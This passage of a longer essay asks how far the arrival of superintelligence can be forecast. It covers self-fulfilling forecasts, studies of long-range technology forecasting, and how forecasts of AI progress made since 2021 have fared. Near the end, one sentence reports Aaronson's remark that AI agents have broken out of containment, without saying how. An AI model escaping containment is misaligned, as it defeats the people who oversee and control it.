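MacIntyre thought that computers able to behave like people would face the same limits. They couldn't foresee their own radically new ideas or decisions they hadn't yet made, and they would have to guess about one another as much as we do. If that is right, even a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict the history of the century after its arrival, though it might still foresee much more of it than we can.

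In *A Response to MacIntyre*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1972) agreed with much of an earlier paper by MacIntyre but thought its argument didn't need unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because what they are depends partly on how people understand themselves. A crowd refusing to work is on strike only if the people in it have the idea of a strike. Whether people in 2060 will be "ruled by machines" may likewise depend partly on ideas about rule and consent that they haven't formed yet. Whether they are alive doesn't depend on such ideas, so this affects forecasts of society and politics much more than forecasts of survival.

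### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also react to forecasts. In September 2026, after a series of alarming statements about AI from people in the industry, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) that such predictions are at best educated guesses and more often "delusional musings or power plays in disguise". An executive who says AI will be the most important product in history is selling it, and people who believe the claim will buy AI and help make it true. Véliz thinks predictions can fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. Glasses that secretly record people have failed commercially before, she notes, and customers could make them fail again.

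The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave this process its name in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it started and became true because people acted on it.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. McDonough suggests that Marx helped to prevent the revolution he predicted, because capitalists could read his books, learn what was wrong with capitalism and change how they ran their businesses. Merton had made a similar point in 1936, arguing that socialist teaching encouraged workers to organise in trade unions, which won them better terms. This makes warnings hard to score. If a forecast of an AI disaster leads governments to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong.

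Véliz's argument is strongest where the outcome consists of choices by the public, as with the glasses. It is weaker for AI research, because a few companies and their investors can keep building more capable systems even if most people think the idea is nonsense. Belief also isn't always enough to produce a technology. Governments have believed in fusion and funded it for decades without getting a commercial power plant. The contrast between producing the future and predicting it doesn't always hold either. If a builder with money and a permit says that a house will stand on a certain plot next year, that is both a plan and quite a good prediction. An AI executive's financial interest is a reason to check what they say, but their plans are still evidence of what their company will try to do.

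The blog The Underground Thomist argues that even if every human action has a cause, nobody could predict human behaviour with certainty, because predicting changes the system. However, two papers from 1954, one by the social scientist Herbert Simon and one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can allow for its own effects under fairly mild conditions.

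Suppose a pollster publishes the forecast that a candidate will get x percent of the vote. The higher the forecast, the fewer of the candidate's supporters bother to turn out, so that the actual result is

f(x) = 60 − x/2

A pollster can publish a correct forecast even when the forecast changes the vote. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent if no forecast were published, and loses half a point for every point in the published forecast. If the pollster publishes 60 percent, the candidate gets 30. If the pollster corrects this and publishes 30, the candidate gets 45. A correct forecast has to satisfy x = 60 − x/2, which gives x = 40. If the pollster publishes 40 percent, the candidate loses 20 points and gets exactly 40.

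The general result requires the response to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so if it changes without jumps in between, at least one forecast must equal its outcome.

If the response does jump, there may be no such point. Suppose a government ignores any published risk of an AI disaster below 50 percent, which leaves the true risk at 80 percent. If the published figure is 50 percent or more, the government bans the technology and the risk falls to 10 percent. Any figure below 50 percent is then too low and any other figure is too high, so even a forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would have no correct number to publish.

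There can also be several correct forecasts. In a case like Merton's bank, 10 percent of depositors might withdraw their money if the newspapers predict 10 percent, and 90 percent might if the newspapers predict 90. Either forecast would come true if published, so whoever publishes one helps to choose the outcome. Véliz's worry about powerful forecasters makes most sense in cases like this.

The 1954 results show that a correct public forecast can exist, but finding it requires knowing how people will respond. Pollsters can study earlier elections, but nobody has comparable data on how companies and governments respond to forecasts of superintelligence. It is unclear even whether a confident forecast would make superintelligence less likely by alarming regulators or more likely by attracting investors. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by some date is 60 + bx percent when the published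 forecast is x percent. The correct forecast is then 60/(1 − b). If b is −0.5, because the forecast mainly causes alarm, the correct forecast is 40 percent. If b is 0.25, because it mainly attracts money, the correct forecast is 80 percent. A forecaster who knew everything else about AI, but not how people would react, couldn't tell which of the two to publish.

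## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

The agnostic's fourth premise is that forecasters have a poor record with developments like a Singularity. This section begins with the forecasts of the people who first described the Singularity, because they gave dates for it.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. By 2000, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. Good was wrong about the date, but he had called the event only "more probable than not", and forecasts made with that level of confidence should be expected to be wrong fairly often.

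Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005. By December 2026, AI systems did better than almost anyone at some intellectual work, including much of mathematics and programming, but not at everything. The period Vinge gave has four years left, so nobody can tell yet whether his forecast was right.

An older prediction shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on who judges it. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer would be able to pass for a person at least 30 percent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. No computer came close in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed Turing's test. Many AI researchers thought it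 had fooled the judges mainly because of the disguise. Language models passed more convincingly about ten years later. Turing's predicted date was therefore too early by either 14 years or about 24, depending on whether the 2014 result counts.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s. For 95 of them, Armstrong could work out a single date for human-level AI, for example by taking the middle of a range. These dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. In the fifteen predictions that had already failed, forecasters had also tended to put AI about twenty years away.

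Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so predictions don't seem to follow this pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. They had apparently read a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" as a record of whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the people properly, 54 percent of researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, against 27 percent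 of other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group was right.

The fifteen failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Until human-level AI exists, every predicted date that passes counts as a failure, so the success rate must be zero however skilled the forecasters are. People who named dates still in the future can't have failed yet, and the median date in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, is 2030.

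People who publicly predict a date may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 people working in AI and computer science, whom AI Impacts describes as "not especially optimistic". Most correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to count the whole survey as one prediction in their collection.

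### Fourteen percent or seventy-six

Forecasts of human-level AI are a small and unusual sample, so forecasts of other technologies are useful too. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Kahn's biographer, quoted by Open Philanthropy, called "the fundamental text" of futurology. It lists 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list.

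*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Mullins, one of those colleagues, later did the same for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), using only forecasts of ten years or more and adding subjects such as population and the economy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from reports, a magazine article and a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them.

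| Study | Forecasts | Time range | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Up to 33 years | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%, but about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Mostly up to 20 years | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents | 10 years or more | The event happened close to the predicted date | 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11–20, 36% beyond 20 |
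| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s | 20–30 years | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% on average |

An agnostic could quote the 14 percent and an enthusiast the 76, but the two figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as close if its error was within 30 percent of its time range, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, Good's forecast would have succeeded if the machine had appeared as late as 2010. Kott and Perconti counted anything that existed in 2020 or earlier. Suppose somebody in 1995 predicted a certain battlefield robot for 2020, and an army had one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but it would fail the 30 percent rule because the robot came 15 years early and the rule allows seven and a half.

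People seem to be much better at predicting whether a technology will exist by some distant date than at predicting when it will appear. Similarly, in the sample studied by Fye and colleagues, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while extrapolation from data did best on timing. Forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. If that holds for AI, an agnostic who distrusts a predicted date has no general reason to expect the event to come later than that.

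Mullins's longer-range forecasts were less precise, even though their success rate was no lower. Under the 30 percent rule, a ten-year forecast succeeds if the event falls within a six-year period, while a thirty-year forecast is allowed eighteen years. Mullins also found that expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the extrapolation of numerical trends, but nearly all the expert opinions came from a single report published in 1964.

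Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts generously. A single tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough for full marks, and judges could give part marks. If a source said that a technology was possible provided some research succeeded, they rewrote this as a flat prediction that it would exist, which could help or hurt the forecaster. The list also contains contradictory predictions, such as that no aircraft or ground vehicle will carry a laser weapon and that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. The 76 percent is therefore an average across forecasters who disagreed, and no single forecaster had to choose well between the conflicting predictions.

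### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked at the record of long-range forecasts to find out how far Open Philanthropy should rely on them. His main conclusion in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* was that the record is very hard to learn from.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a group of experts predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in the 1970s if wide access means thousands of people, but not until this century if it means billions. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The true figure was about 370, and it didn't reach 380 until around 2005. This forecast still counts as correct under the 30 percent rule, which allows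 it an error of eight years either way.

Some precise forecasts can't be checked because nobody recorded the figures needed. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and nobody knows whether the other 326 were more or less accurate.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Without them, we can't tell whether someone whose predictions came true half the time was overconfident or had correctly been 50 percent sure of each. Kahn and Wiener did call their innovations "very likely", and fewer than half arrived on time, so they were overconfident. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard a forecast was. Anyone can get a high score with predictions like "in ten years the world will have more than five billion people", and few studies compare forecasters with a simple rule such as extending the current trend. Fye and Mullins used models of random guessing for comparison, but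 Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by them.

People arguing about whether forecasting works tend to cite a few memorable successes or failures, depending on their side. Such examples, including Szilard's prediction of a nuclear chain reaction and Bhabha's prediction of fusion power stations, don't show how often forecasts succeed.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He was trying to avoid selective memory, and these writers hadn't become famous for predicting correctly. They had also thought fairly carefully about technologies comparable in some ways to advanced AI.

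*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) considered only the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thought this record was fine. He added that today's AI forecasters make much more effort, surveying hundreds of researchers, spending thousands of hours on reports and training to estimate probabilities.

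In a 1964 essay about the world of 2014, for example, Asimov predicted that robots would exist but be neither common nor very good, that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that household appliances would run on long-lived radioactive batteries. The first two predictions were right, but how much credit they deserve depends on what other people expected in 1964, and "not very good" is open to interpretation. Karnofsky accepted that many of the verdicts were debatable.

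The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists and found a much worse record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent, and Buckminster Fuller made too few checkable predictions to rate. According to Linch (2022), Luu concluded, contrary to Karnofsky, that the record of futurists is quite bad overall and that this is evidence against current efforts to predict the distant future.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of people. Three novelists are too few to represent futurists in general, and popular futurists may gain more readers by being exciting than by being right. Luu's notes on the futurists' methods may be more useful than the percentages. Kaku relied on the exponential progress of a few favourite technologies. John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers, was too vague to score exactly but probably did better than all but one of the others. An AI forecaster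 who extends a single curve until it reaches superintelligence is using a method more like Kaku's, even if the report took many hours to prepare.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting the forecasts himself. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts for a total of more than 80,000 probabilities about politics and economics. Every question had a fixed list of answers, such as that a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he knew how well random guessing would do. Most of the forecasts he called long-term covered only three to five years.

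In Tetlock's study, experts forecast hardly better in their own field than outside it, and they had trouble beating a forecaster who assumed that things would happen as often as they had before. People who held rigidly to one theory did worse than those who drew on several. Tetlock says the study didn't show that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though reviewers often reported that it did. He later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that description.

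A few of Tetlock's forecasters had also answered questions about the next 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could check their answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report the results for 13 people who made forecasts in 1988 and 34 who did so in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the second also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions. Each forecast received a Brier score,

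(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. When specialists gave an event a probability above 50 percent, it happened 77 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. On the 25-year border questions, both groups scored about 0.15. Someone who knew in advance that 9 of the 40 possible changes would happen, and gave each the same probability, would have scored 0.17. This suggests that the forecasters had a little knowledge of which borders would move even 25 years ahead.

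*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also measures how often, in the same forecasts, a randomly chosen event that happened was rated more likely than a randomly chosen event that didn't. For forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, this was 97 percent of the time for specialists and 89 percent for other forecasters, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and all three had long been under suspicion. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and most forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Even so, some people can foresee some things in politics 25 years ahead.

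### Time range and type of question

How far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject and on the forecaster's skill. In Tetlock's long-range data, the average error grew two and a half times as fast for forecasts about borders as for forecasts about nuclear weapons. In his later tournaments, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, did clearly better and were nearly as accurate at a year as at four months.

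Forecasts about computers and information have generally done better than others. Albright's panel found this for forecasts made in 1967, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots. Kott and Perconti's judges gave 87 percent to forecasts about military technologies for sensing, communication and command, against 65 percent for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggested that by 1967 the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost were already visible. This record favours people who expect computing to keep improving, but human-level AI may need more than that. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress through large amounts of money and ordinary work, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. They guessed from its age that it probably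 wouldn't be solved soon, but it was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

Premise 4 therefore counts strongly against naming a year for superintelligence, and less strongly against saying that it will come within a few decades because computing keeps improving. It also counts strongly against detailed scenarios. Even at the 87 percent accuracy of Kott and Perconti's best group, ten independent predictions would all be right only about a quarter of the time.

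None of these studies scored whole scenarios, and they counted only the predictions that people made. Kott and Perconti point out that failing to foresee an important technology is as serious as predicting one that never appears, but their 76 percent figure leaves out such failures. A forecaster could therefore score very well while missing an important technology.

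## How forecasts about AI have fared since 2021

Most of the older forecasts did not include probabilities. Since 2022, however, researchers have asked hundreds of people to estimate the probabilities of precisely defined developments in AI, and some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The rules rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

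By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
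| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

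The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two rules that require no expertise, which are to assume that nothing will change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen,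 which favours both rules. On the AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have been badly wrong.

### Mathematics decades early

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts, including prominent AI scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts' figure for 2030 was 20 percent, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and only one had been solved by the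 time of the survey.

AI researchers as a group expected to wait longer. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the 2023 survey the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The small shift between the surveys may mean nothing, because analysts have to use judgement to produce these dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. But no reasonable choice of curve would turn a widespread expectation of 2026 into a median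 of 2054.

In September 2026, less than two years after the second survey, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October the company released hundreds of other results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought one of them "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

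Someone with a median date of 2054 may still have given a solution by 2026 a small chance. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent. Events with a 7 percent chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so a single one can't show that a forecaster is unreliable.

The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath are stronger evidence of a mistake, because they were off by years on scores that anyone could track. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 75 percent by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts expected it to reach 90 percent by then. According to Todd, AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. An earlier group of forecasters had also underestimated progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared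 so far* reports that AI passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent.

How wrong a forecast looks also depends on how the question is worded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answering *When will AI solve a millennium problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician finds together with an AI wouldn't count.

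### Which forecasts were too slow

Mathematics was the most dramatic case, but Todd found that most of the forecasts from the previous 18 months were also too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, Todd had expected AI to score 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI scored 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

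Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and so had an interest in finding fast progress. But the scoring includes Todd's own misses, and the institute's surveys contain similar errors. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panellists forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

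The experts' median matches what the older trend would have given. If task length doubles every seven months, as it has on average since 2019, then over the 8.4 months from the survey's opening to the end of the year it grows to

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

If it doubles every four months, closer to the rate since 2024, it grows to about 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows that extending a trend gives different answers depending on which years you use. Todd writes that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends.

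Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected AI to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 81. Predictions by well-known people in AI have a worse record. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them and counted four as misses, all because the predicted events had not happened in time. For example, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the site picks the most attention-getting ones. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, and thinks that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty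 well.

Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within a year or a year and a half. LEAP panellists who thought a Millennium solution likely often cited this remark in their written reasons, while those who thought it unlikely mostly ignored or dismissed such remarks. The problem he meant was Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved 20 months after the remark.

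### How "AI 2027" has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check the many numerical predictions in their scenario, "AI 2027", and measure how fast events have moved compared with it. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies were worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so a rise predicted to take about two months took about six, a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue rose slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

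In February 2026 they estimated that events overall were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At that rate, the world in December 2026, 20 months after the scenario was published, would be where the scenario placed it between June and October 2026.

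An event that comes at 77 percent of the predicted pace takes 30 percent longer than predicted. By Fye and colleagues' 30 percent rule, "AI 2027" is therefore near the border between a close forecast and a miss, which is a good result for such a detailed forecast. However, its writers calculated the pace themselves, and the figure depends on how they average. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised it from about 65 percent to 75 percent.

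The exact scenario in "AI 2027" proved false within months. "AI 2027" predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. Premise 2, that a detailed scenario is improbable, therefore held for "AI 2027". Still, readers who used the scenario as a rough guide to the pace of AI development did better than those who relied on most expert surveys.

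Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Williams writes that it has "held up surprisingly well". This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because people remember a successful scenario and forget the others from the same year. "AI 2027" is a fairer test, since it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

Even people who expected fast progress have recently underestimated it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7, which would put AI's contribution to the speed of progress five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of reaching that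 level by November had been less than 4 percent. METR's estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3.

### The economy

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Someone who correctly predicted AI's results in mathematics and inferred that the economy must be changing just as fast would have been wrong about the economy. This supports the agnostic's first premise, that one part of a Singularity can happen without the others.

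It is less clear that these forecasts took any skill. GDP and employment usually change slowly, so anyone who habitually expects little change will usually be right about them. This is why the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament. But the rule doesn't help anyone recognise when things are about to change, and the same habit makes people miss a rapid improvement in AI.

### Two ways to read the record

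For an agnostic, the record since 2021 is good evidence for premise 4. Superforecasters have the best measured record of any group, and they gave a 2.3 percent chance to something that happened. More than a thousand AI researchers were wrong about their own field by almost 30 years. Experts also disagreed so much that policymakers who asked only one could have got almost any answer. In LEAP's first surveys, a quarter of experts put the chance of a Millennium solution by 2040 above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

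A critic of agnosticism can grant all this and still object that the errors mostly ran in one direction. If forecasts are good, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next. If you now think an event has a 20 percent chance, but expect to raise this to 40 percent by next year whatever happens, you should raise it today. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A long series of large changes in the same direction suggests that people reacted too slowly to the evidence.

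The agnostic can reply that nobody knows how long this will continue. In Good's time and for decades afterwards, predicted dates for human-level AI tended to be too early. The "AI 2027" forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasters who underestimated recent progress may now overcorrect, especially if one of its causes, such as rapid growth in investment, comes to an end.

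The critic's stronger point is that giving 2.3 percent to a gold medal by 2025 is a confident prediction that it won't happen. Someone who had no idea how fast AI would improve couldn't justify that number. The forecasters' errors therefore count as much against confident expectations of slow progress as against confident expectations of a Singularity.

People often go from "nobody knows" to "probably not much will happen", and LEAP's first survey may contain an example. The panel considered three scenarios for 2030. The average expert gave 28 percent to the slow one, in which AI hardly improves on its 2025 level, and 23 percent to the rapid one. These figures are forecasts of which scenario the panel itself will choose in 2030, rather than direct probabilities of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its report after readers complained that it had blurred this difference,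 according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Agnosticism gave no reason to favour the slow scenario in 2025, and by late 2026, after AI had solved Millennium problems, that scenario was hard to take seriously.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical academic computer scientists would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that now that both have happened, people keep naming new signs to wait for. An agnostic who refuses to take any sign as evidence has moved from ordinary agnosticism to the view that the future is unknowable in principle.

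### From five years to a Singularity

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the long run, because those views might then deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

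This result means that nobody can use the tournament scores to choose between optimists and pessimists. It doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. The groups differed very little in accuracy, so there was little difference in skill that could correlate with anything else. Similarly, if everyone in a class gets between 70 and 72 on a test, the marks won't predict who does well at university, even if the subject matters a great deal.

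The content of recent progress is more informative than the forecasters' scores. Consider three views about AI. On the first, AI improves quickly and then causes an intelligence explosion. On the second, it improves just as quickly but levels off before that. On the third, it improves slowly throughout. Suppose you gave them credences of 10, 30 and 60 percent in 2022, and thought that the results of 2025 and 2026 had a 40 percent chance of happening on either of the fast views but only 4 percent on the slow view. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the probability of the evidence and rescales so that the total is 100 percent:

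- Explosion: 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, which becomes 22 percent.
- Fast, then levelling off: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120, which becomes 65 percent.
- Slow: 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024, which becomes 13 percent.

Your credence in an explosion has more than doubled because the evidence has mostly ruled out the slow view, so the last few years are some evidence about a Singularity. But levelling off is still three times as likely as an explosion, because the results were equally likely on both views. Better benchmark data could make you nearly certain that the slow view is wrong and still leave your credence in an explosion at 25 percent.

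Success in mathematics is also a limited guide to the rest of the world. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try many times and discard its failures, while someone testing a new drug or law has to wait for results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's 372 papers, though he had no doubt some of the ideas would become useful once people understood them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore does not refute Max More's doubts about how fast a superintelligence could change the world.

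LEAP's experts seem to have reasoned in a similar way, at least until the spring of 2026. By then they had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, but most of them only slightly. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AI able to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work would exist before 2100. If such AI does come, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these estimates imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The survey closed before that autumn's results in mathematics.

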